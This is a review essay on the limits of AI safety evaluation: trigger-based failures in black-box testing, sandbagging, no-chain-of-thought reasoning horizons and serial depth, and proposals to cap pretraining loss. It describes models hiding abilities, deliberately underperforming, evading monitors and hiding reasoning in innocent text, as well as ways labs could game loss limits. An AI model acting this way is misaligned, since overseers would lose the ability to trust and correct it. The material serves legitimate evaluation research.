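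The model must also behave in the test as it would in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how misleading tests can be when it doesn't. Suppose a model always causes harm when its input contains a certain trigger and never otherwise, and that the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test inputs but in half of all inputs in real use. After 10,000 random tests, there is a 90% chance that the trigger has never appeared. By Srivastava's formula, any method of estimating the rate of harm in real use from those tests would have an average error of at least 11 percentage points in the worst case. The testers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

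This can happen without any scheming. In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers rarely tested a self-driving car in snow, but its owner lives in a snowy region. If the testers can choose their inputs, Srivastava's proof of such a large gap requires the deployment setting to contain something the testers lack, such as a secret key.

If a model deliberately imitates a weaker one, more tests may not help. Suppose a developer initially sees a 50% chance that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a 48% chance that it has the ability and will show it, and a 2% chance that it has the ability and will hide it perfectly. Thorough tests find no sign of the ability, which rules out the second possibility. The chance that the model is hiding the ability is now 2/52, or about 3.8%, and further tests of the same kind won't change that. The developer can be about 96% confident that the model lacks the ability,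 which is enough for a decision that needs 95% confidence but not for one that needs 99.9%.

To become more confident, the developer needs separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. In an essay for Redwood Research, Clymer suggests checking whether the model can come up with sandbagging as a strategy, and whether its scores depart suspiciously from the trend across earlier models. The first check will help less as models get better at strategic reasoning.

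### Relying on demonstrations alone

Some researchers would avoid the problem by basing policy only on what models have demonstrably done. If testers show that a model can copy itself across the internet or design a bioweapon, governments can act on that, so these researchers think the priority should be to find such demonstrations quickly. They compare AI with aircraft, which are safe because they fly only in conditions that engineers designed them for. But a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of what matters about an aircraft's surroundings, while people use language models in far more varied settings.

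The proposal also leaves open what to do when testers find nothing. People are likely to find that reassuring, especially if a release depends on the result. If developers may proceed until someone demonstrates a danger, safety still depends on testers eliciting the dangerous ability before anyone uses it to cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart think developers must act by the time a danger is demonstrated, at the latest, and want red lines conservative enough to allow for abilities testers have missed.

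## The view that bounds should be set on single abilities, such as reasoning without written steps

Some safety arguments depend on a model lacking one particular ability, so a developer may need to bound only that ability rather than everything the model can do. Suppose the organisers of the crossword contest don't know how good the phone model is, but the contest app records every word the model writes. If the model has to write out its working to finish a puzzle, the organisers can catch anyone who uses it. They therefore only need to know how much of a puzzle the model can solve without writing anything down.

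Developers are in a similar position with models that might have harmful goals. People and monitoring software can read a model's chain of thought, but they can't reliably read the calculations inside the network. Supporters of narrow bounds argue that a seriously harmful plan takes a lot of reasoning and that a model can do only a little reasoning without writing it down, so the plan will show up in writing. The limit on unwritten reasoning is an upper bound on a single ability. If it holds, it also covers plans no tester has thought of, which the tests in the cyber template could not do.

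### Why one pass can do only so much

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, often several dozen. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes the text so far through all its layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but it needs the output of the layer below before it can start. The last layer's results can reach the first layer only as a written token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning therefore makes 1,000 extra passes, one after another, before it answers.

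A game with cups shows the difference this makes. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them. Someone reads out a list of *n* shuffles and asks where the ball ends up. The answer is a composition of *n* functions, *f*ₙ(…*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*))…). A model that can write steps notes the ball's position after each shuffle, so each pass only has to look up and apply one shuffle.

A model that has to answer without written steps can still combine the shuffles in parallel. It can merge the first two into a single rearrangement, the next two into another, and so on, and then keep merging the results in pairs until one is left. This takes about log₂ *n* rounds for *n* shuffles, or about 10 for 1,000. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while the model has a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists widely believe that no network of fixed depth and reasonable size can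 solve this puzzle for lists of every length.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises general results on what transformers can compute without written steps. It describes computations as circuits, which are networks of simple operations. A circuit's depth is its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Earlier researchers proved that shallow circuits can reproduce any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Depending on the assumptions, the depth of these circuits either stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer that writes no steps therefore can't solve problems that need deeper circuits. Under widely believed conjectures, these include some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, such as planning a series of actions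 whose results are partly random.

Written steps remove this limit because a model can work through a deep circuit one operation at a time, writing down each result and looking up the earlier ones it needs. With enough written steps, even a shallow transformer could in principle carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can do efficiently.

These theorems apply as the input grows without limit, but real models accept only a limited amount of text. If each layer could do one round of merging, 20 layers would be enough for a million shuffles. The theorems therefore don't rule out a real model solving the cup puzzle at every length it will be given. An experiment is needed to find out whether a model has learned to do this.

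### Counting the steps in a real model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also calculate a figure for particular models. Their "opaque serial depth" is the longest chain of operations between one point that people can read and the next. Formally, the depth of a network *f* with *S* parameters is

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* that compute *f*, of size polynomial in *S*, of the longest path in *C*

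The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which would make any computation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one operation, and adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. A unit that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total therefore has depth 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

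Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method to find that, at the maximum text length, the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models was at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the depth of the largest model. They also wrote a program that computes a bound in a few seconds, though this bound is about 28% higher than the one they worked out by hand.

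The design of a model can make much more difference than its size. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure with slightly different rules for counting operations. An earlier version on the blog of Redwood Research gives a rule of thumb for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Here the width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If its designers let it feed its internal state back into itself 1,000 times without producing readable text, the depth rises to about 5.2 million. An unreadable memory that the model keeps between tasks can make the depth grow without limit. Redwood Research found no depth above 17,000 among open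 models that reason in a written chain of thought.

A developer can calculate this bound before training, so it can inform decisions about what to build. However, the bound depends on which points in the computation count as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a model that drafts a block of text and repeatedly revises it. The model's depth bound was 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard model if people can't interpret the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can.

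Sheffield and colleagues decide such cases by how the model learned to produce its output. Roughly, they count the output as readable if the model first learned it from material that people understand, and its developers have not since added new kinds of output or retrained it to use the old ones as a code for something else. This condition is easy to check, but later training could make the writing illegible without changing the measured depth.

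No one can convert 5,160 operations into minutes of human thought, either. A model might waste most of its operations, or use a few of them to recall the answer to a problem that would take a person an hour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that practical systems are often far less efficient than the theoretical optimum. The depth figure limits what an architecture could do in sequence, but a safety argument depends on which tasks the trained model can do, and researchers have to test the model to find that out.

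### Three minutes without writing anything down

Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, made the measurements that led to the main study of this ability. Greenblatt collected 907 mostly easy competition math problems and had models answer them immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also included filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, or repeated the problem several times. Filler gives the model more places to work in parallel but doesn't add depth. With the repeats, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that the model estimated would take a typical contestant three to four minutes.

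In June 2026, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and many co-authors extended this work in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also known as *Think Fast* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, the use of software tools, and questions about scheming and hidden messages. Some questions needed a one-token answer, and others a longer text or a series of actions. The researchers used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

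They measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the average time a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. For some benchmarks they had recorded times, for others they ran small trials, and for the rest they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. The second was how much written reasoning another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, needed. It tried each question eight times, and the researchers took the smallest number of reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. They dropped questions that it never solved.

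For each model, they then fitted a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of difficulty. In terms of human time *t*, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the same kind of figure that METR reports for long tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, Ward and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of benchmarks, questions and model runs.

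| | Human time | o3-mini reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of GPT-5.5 | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Doubling time (95% interval) | 373 days (167–691) | 437 days (341–571) |
| Median projection for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Median projection for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

Even at the slow end of the interval, the horizon would reach almost 10 minutes by 2030. The token figures look more precise partly because the researchers allowed for errors in the human times but not in the token counts. For comparison, the horizon on software tasks where models may write out their reasoning had doubled about every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning, an encouraging result for anyone who relies on reading it.

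The estimates in the table rest on less data than they appear to. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes. In the online discussion of the study, one reader noted that only one of the short-answer benchmarks behind the main result had tasks longer than half an hour. The researchers replied that adding the longer-answer and agent tasks barely changed the trend, but in those tasks a model may be able to hide its reasoning in code comments.

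The same reader was uneasy about the human times that came from Claude. Using only questions with measured times gives a similar doubling time of 349 days, but the interval widens to between 166 and 1,883 days. In response to the discussion, the researchers also left out each benchmark in turn. A few had a strong influence, but no single omission changed the conclusion about the trend. The evidence that the horizon is growing is fairly good, but the pace and level are uncertain.

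### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

Three months later, the researchers ran most of the same benchmarks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and reported the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The suite no longer had enough tasks that were too hard for the model, so the curve was based on little data about where its success rate falls.

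On the short-answer benchmarks alone, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, and its interval had no meaningful upper end. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which cut the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied, the estimate was about 9 minutes. They concluded that the true figure was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

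One commenter objected to the imaginary benchmarks in the discussion of the Astra result, because the data left open that Astra might succeed at 60% of tasks that take two to four hours. The commenter preferred to conclude that the model had no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. The researchers answered that Astra does badly on several short puzzles, so it would surely fail some much longer ones. That is plausible, but the top of their range still comes from scores they assumed. The bottom of the range is already higher than the 7 minutes that the June study projected for 2028.

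Reasoning without written steps is also many abilities. On the individual benchmarks for which the researchers could fit a curve, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. It got only 24% of the crossword questions right, but it made no mistakes in following chains of up to ten look-ups, a task much like the cup puzzle. GPT-5.5 had scored 63% on that look-up task.

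In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), Rohan Subramani informally tested such chains using facts the models had to remember. To answer one question, a model had to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani then made the chain longer by describing Belgrade indirectly. The table shows how often Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered correctly in a single word.

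| How the question identified Belgrade | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the same capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the same capital on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani ran each question 20 or 50 times and estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps of this kind and Sol two or three. People who know the facts could answer each question in under two minutes, so Astra fails some tasks far shorter than its estimated horizon. A horizon averaged over many benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how well a model does any particular kind of reasoning.

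Network depth doesn't explain the jump very well. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the computation depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once in a pass. Subramani suspects that looping gives the model several chances to recall facts stored in its early layers, so the same depth would allow more steps of reasoning. If so, a limit on depth alone would miss the change.

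Several experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). A bound that relies on the standard design would not apply to those companies' models.

### Turning the horizon into an upper bound

Ward and colleagues present their horizon as a lower bound on how much a model can reason without revealing it. Reasoning models normally write before they answer, so a ban on writing may make them perform unusually badly. Better prompts or filler could improve their performance. With 500 numbers of filler, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%, although filler lowered its score on a set of questions about scheming. A model might also learn to hide reasoning in text that looks innocent, which the tests don't measure.

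The choice of a 50% success rate is another problem, because a developer who must rule out a harmful plan needs to know the task length at which success becomes rare. In the fit that gave Astra a horizon of 19 minutes, the success rate is 80% for 1.5-minute tasks, 34% for one-hour tasks and 13% for ten-hour tasks. It doesn't fall to 1% until the tasks take more than 1,200 hours. That last figure isn't credible, especially since the researchers had assumed that Astra would fail every task in the imaginary benchmarks, but it shows how little one can infer about low success rates from a 50% horizon.

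An upper bound would need a different study. Researchers could train a copy of the model to answer immediately, rewarding it only when its first token is right. They would use a wide range of tasks, try different kinds of filler, and continue until further training brought little improvement. Deng, Choi and Shieber described a related method in 2024 that gradually teaches a model to do without its written steps. The trained copy might gain abilities that the original lacks, but that would make the bound more cautious.

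The researchers would then test the copy on new tasks, including many that are too long for it. The tasks would have to involve reasoning similar to the kind the safety argument is about, such as choosing which of several changes to a program would create a hidden flaw. If the copy failed all 300 independent tasks of a given kind and length, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate on such tasks is below 1%. For multiple-choice questions, they would have to allow for lucky guesses.

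Bounding a single ability is more feasible than bounding everything a model can do, because researchers can write as many puzzles with known answers as they need and mark them automatically. The original *Think Fast* suite was also cheap to run. But training on arithmetic and puzzles may not draw out hidden reasoning about people or strategy, for which there are few reliable answers to reward. The bound would also have to be measured again for the next model, since abilities can change a lot with one new model, as Astra shows.

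### How much reasoning a harmful plan takes

Even a sound upper bound on unwritten reasoning is useful only if harmful plans require more reasoning than the bound allows. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt that it's enough for complex, long-term plans to gain power, but expect 25 minutes to allow much more subversion. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging takes no more than three steps, and that escaping from a developer's servers takes many. These are informed guesses, and nobody has measured how much reasoning these actions require.

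OpenAI has already relied on a version of this argument. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes avoid detection by OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, and inferred that the risk might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The system card also plots the unwritten time horizon on mathematics problems against models' release dates. Unwritten reasoning is the right ability to track, but mathematics results alone can't show how much of it Astra could use for sabotage.

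Testers could replace the guesses by using the second measure of difficulty in *Think Fast*. They could ask a capable model to plan an act of sabotage in a sealed test environment, let it write as much as it liked, and record the shortest reasoning that produced a workable plan. If that took 20,000 tokens and the model's unwritten horizon was 1,500, the developer still could not be sure of the apparent margin, because the test would show only that 20,000 tokens are enough, and someone might later find a workable plan that needs 1,000.

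## The view that training should stop at a shared limit on pretraining loss

A developer that measures only the abilities it worries about can miss one that nobody has thought of. In the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits set partly by a more general measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before its later training. No company would cross a limit until people had made a stated advance in understanding and monitoring AI. Such a limit would cover models that nobody has trained yet, without requiring a list of what those models can't do.

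### What loss measures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like" and gives every possible next token a probability. If "chocolate" gets 50%, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it gets only 10%, the loss is 2.30. Developers average this over all *N* tokens of a text that the model did not see in training:

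loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019 and has used its own unpublished code as the test text since GPT-3.5. The table converts the losses in Pachocki's essay to perplexities.

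| Point on OpenAI's curve | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Models began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Pachocki's window for further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 |

These seemingly small differences add up over a long text. When the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 37% to 47%. For a 1,000-token program, the model with the lower loss assigns the whole program a probability about 10^100 times higher.

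### The case for a general number

Pachocki argues that the industry's many techniques mostly draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge amount of text. To predict the next line of a program, for example, it helps to know what the program is for and which mistakes programmers make. Better predictions may therefore also improve a model's performance on tasks that nobody has written a test for. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities have come mainly from better prediction. According to Stanciuc's summary of the essay in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026), as OpenAI's loss fell, its models became fluent in conversation, then gained expert-level cybersecurity skills, and then produced results on open mathematical problems.

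Barnett and Thiergart raised the problem that a set of tests fails if its designers overlook one serious threat. A shared limit on pretraining loss would help with this. Sandbagging is also less of a worry, because pretraining penalises every bad prediction and so gives a model little opportunity to underperform on purpose.

A developer can also estimate the loss before training is finished, whereas most tests for dangerous abilities need a trained model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with the curve *L*(*C*) = *aC^b* + *c*, where *C* is the computing power used in training and *c* is a floor that the loss can't go below, however large *C* is. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and its prediction, made shortly after the run began, was accurate. A company could therefore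 find out that a planned run would cross a limit and scale the run down.

Pachocki got the window of 0.68 to 0.70 by extrapolating from recent progress. The window is a guess about when further transformative abilities will appear, and Pachocki doesn't know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. Pachocki also expects that, in the same window, today's methods of auditing models will work less well and models will get better at recognising tests.

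The window may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had little test text. Pachocki also thinks that AI could drive fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027. These might outpace advances in monitoring and safety, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (Reuters, 2026).

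Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it should start. He gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of an advance that would let companies go further.

On 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, raise that limit in stages and show adequate safeguards before each stage (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief points out that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. That is a serious gap if each company calculates its loss on its own private code.

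### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan illustrated this with models that have nearly the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's capability index, a single scale for overall ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures. The table adds scores from a similar public index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks.

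| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | about 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

The two indices agree closely, so the gaps are not an artifact of Anthropic's scale. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024, so the difference between GPT-4o and o1 equals about a year of progress. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but o3 scored higher by about ten points or more on both indices. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o.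 If so, their gains came from later training and from the reasoning they learned to write out during it.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its score by altering its training or the format of the test. The third is that limiting only loss would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to agree is that reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to get them by deceiving whatever checks its work.

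Kaplan would instead combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other companies, and outside evaluators would work inside the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures would detect progress that loss misses. But a test of whether a model can evade monitoring can understate its ability if the model sandbags or is poorly elicited, and a capability index covers only tasks that someone has written.

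Kaplan's figures are weaker evidence against the proposal than they seem. Pachocki suggested limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and named progress outside pretraining as one of the idea's difficulties. The figures also come from models from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's loss barely changed. They show that ability can rise a lot at constant loss, but not what happens when loss falls quickly, as it has in 2026.

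### The same text in more tokens

Even an honest comparison of two companies' losses can mislead, because companies split text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), David Manheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token then covers less text and is easier to predict on average, which lowers the loss per token.

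Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. One model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its loss is 1.0 per token. The other splits it into 1,300 tokens, so its loss is about 0.77 per token. Judged by loss per token, the first looks like GPT-3.5 and the second like a model about to solve open mathematical problems. A fixed limit of 0.8 would stop the second company from training further, but not the first.

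The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokens. If the passage has 4,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.25 per character. OpenAI employees quickly replied to Manheim that they had made no specific proposal and that such an adjustment would be easy. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble one test text for all companies. The text would have to stay secret or be replaced often, since a model that had trained on it would predict it unusually well. Kaplan thinks that until such a text exists, people can compare how steeply two companies' losses fall, but not the losses themselves.

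The problem can also affect comparisons within a company. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, twice the size of GPT-3's. OpenAI switched to a different vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for this. If the new vocabulary covers the same code with 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase is many times larger than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the published curve.

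### Raising the loss on purpose

To stay within a limit, a company would need to keep its model's loss high, which is easy to do. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

Auditors would notice that, but a milder version might be harder to spot. Suppose one symbol makes up 1% of the test text, and the company trains its model to give that symbol a probability of one in a million wherever it occurs. Each occurrence then has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average by about 0.13. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would score 0.81, and a little fine-tuning could then restore its ability to predict the symbol.

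Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to recover any skill the company has hidden. To show that it is within the limit, a company would therefore have to prove that its model can't predict text much better than it did in the test. This upper bound depends on elicitation like any other, but it is easier to establish than most because the auditors know exactly which task to train on. Manheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, though sabotaging it on a known text would be trivial.

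Some changes would be hard to classify. Companies might train models to predict several tokens at once for good technical reasons, and the models' loss on single tokens could get worse as a side effect.

### Whether loss bounds ability

Pretraining loss can be a useful warning even if it only correlates with ability. But a limit on loss that is meant to keep the world safe must ensure that models within it don't have the abilities people fear.

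Loss can't guarantee this by itself, because it is an average over tokens. Suppose a model learns a dangerous skill that matters for one token in 10,000, and its probability of getting that token right rises from 10% to 90%. Its loss falls by ln 9 / 10,000, or about 0.0002, which would not show in OpenAI's published figures. Loss also reflects how well a model predicts each token in a single pass, whereas a finished model can write out long reasoning before it answers. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges that chain of thought does not lower perplexity.

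The best data on how fast ability rises at a fixed loss come from models with downloadable weights. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov calculated the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, adjusting for differences in tokens. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the pace of the best open models. Measuring loss on ordinary web text instead of code made little difference.

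If the same held at the leading companies, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold there, especially once a limit made later training the main way to improve models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

These results suggest that a limit on pretraining loss would bound capabilities only temporarily. If the best model allowed under a limit scored ten points below the level at which people expect serious danger, that margin would last about 17 months at 6.9 points a year, or about 13 months at the top of Ivanov's interval. Both estimates are optimistic, because the formula describes a typical model and the most dangerous one may score well above what it predicts.

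It is also unclear how much ability a model gains from a given fall in loss. No model can predict code perfectly, because programmers make arbitrary choices, and nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.30, but 38% if the minimum is 0.60.

Under a limit, companies could also keep finding better training methods without using them, and a thief or a company that broke the agreement could then use them all at once. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, would rather limit computing power or delay the release of new models, and doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Larsen and colleagues also prefer other ways to slow down, but they think a limit on loss would do more good than harm, because companies could correct its faults once they had a common standard.

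### Data that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether pretraining loss limits ability by varying loss and later training separately. They could take base models with losses of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 and give each the same reinforcement learning at 1, 10 and 100 times a baseline amount of compute. If scores levelled off, and at lower values for the models with higher loss, then loss would bound ability for that kind of training. If scores kept rising, loss would only correlate with ability.

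OpenAI's releases roughly match part of this experiment. On Epoch AI's index, models that SemiAnalysis traces to GPT-4o's base rose from about 129 in May 2024 to 142.7 that December, 147.1 the next April and 150.0 in August 2025. The gains shrank, but so did the time between releases, and we can't tell from the scores how much extra training each model had. GPT-5.2 reached 153.3 in December 2025, and Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's curve that GPT-5.2's pretraining differed little from GPT-4's. So there is no sign yet of a firm ceiling.

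Loss may not be necessary for forecasting known tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, provided that the ratio of training text to model size stayed fixed. The case for using loss therefore depends on abilities that nobody has a benchmark for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Companies could test this by listing the abilities they expect before the next large fall in loss, then recording which ones surprised them. They could also review 2023 to 2025. If surprising abilities appeared just as often while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, loss would be a poor warning of new ones.

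## Can testers draw out everything a model can do?

A developer can measure a model's pretraining loss with little elicitation, but testing a finished model takes much more. A low score supports an upper bound only if the testers can rule out that they tried too little and that the model deliberately underperformed, or if they set the bound high enough to allow for both.

### Refusals and prompts

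Developers train their products to refuse some requests, and a refusal scores zero whatever the model knows. Testers therefore prefer a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made one from its open-weight model gpt-oss by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its other abilities. On one set of biology questions, the public version scored about 0% because it always refused, but after further training the model beat the experts' baseline of roughly 20%.

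Helpful-only training works better against some kinds of underperformance than others. In the essay for Redwood Research, Clymer argues that a general reluctance to do harm would show up in many tasks, so training on a few harmful-looking tasks would probably remove it. Helpful-only training is less likely to change a model that underperforms only on a few strategically important tasks. A helpful-only model might also do badly because it imitates people. If testers ask it to fool a detector that reads its internal state, it may write what a person would write instead of working out what would fool the detector.

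Outside testers often can't get an unrestricted version of a model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study, notes that Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. A low score from the limited version doesn't set an upper bound on the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's own staff could use.

The wording of a prompt can also change a score unpredictably. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which testers tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, on several models. Some apparently irrelevant prompts raised the scores of ordinary models, and different models responded to different prompts. Testers who try only a few sensible prompts can therefore miss some ability even when a model isn't deliberately underperforming.

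### Scaffolding and computing time

A scaffold can determine whether a model completes a task. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that agents with a weak scaffold only produced plans for choosing training data, while agents with a strong one produced working procedures. It recommends testing a model at several levels of support, from an open instruction to a scripted pipeline. A skilled attacker can script such a pipeline, so a bound on misuse should include tests with heavy support. A bound on what a model would do by itself, however, should depend more on results from the open instruction.

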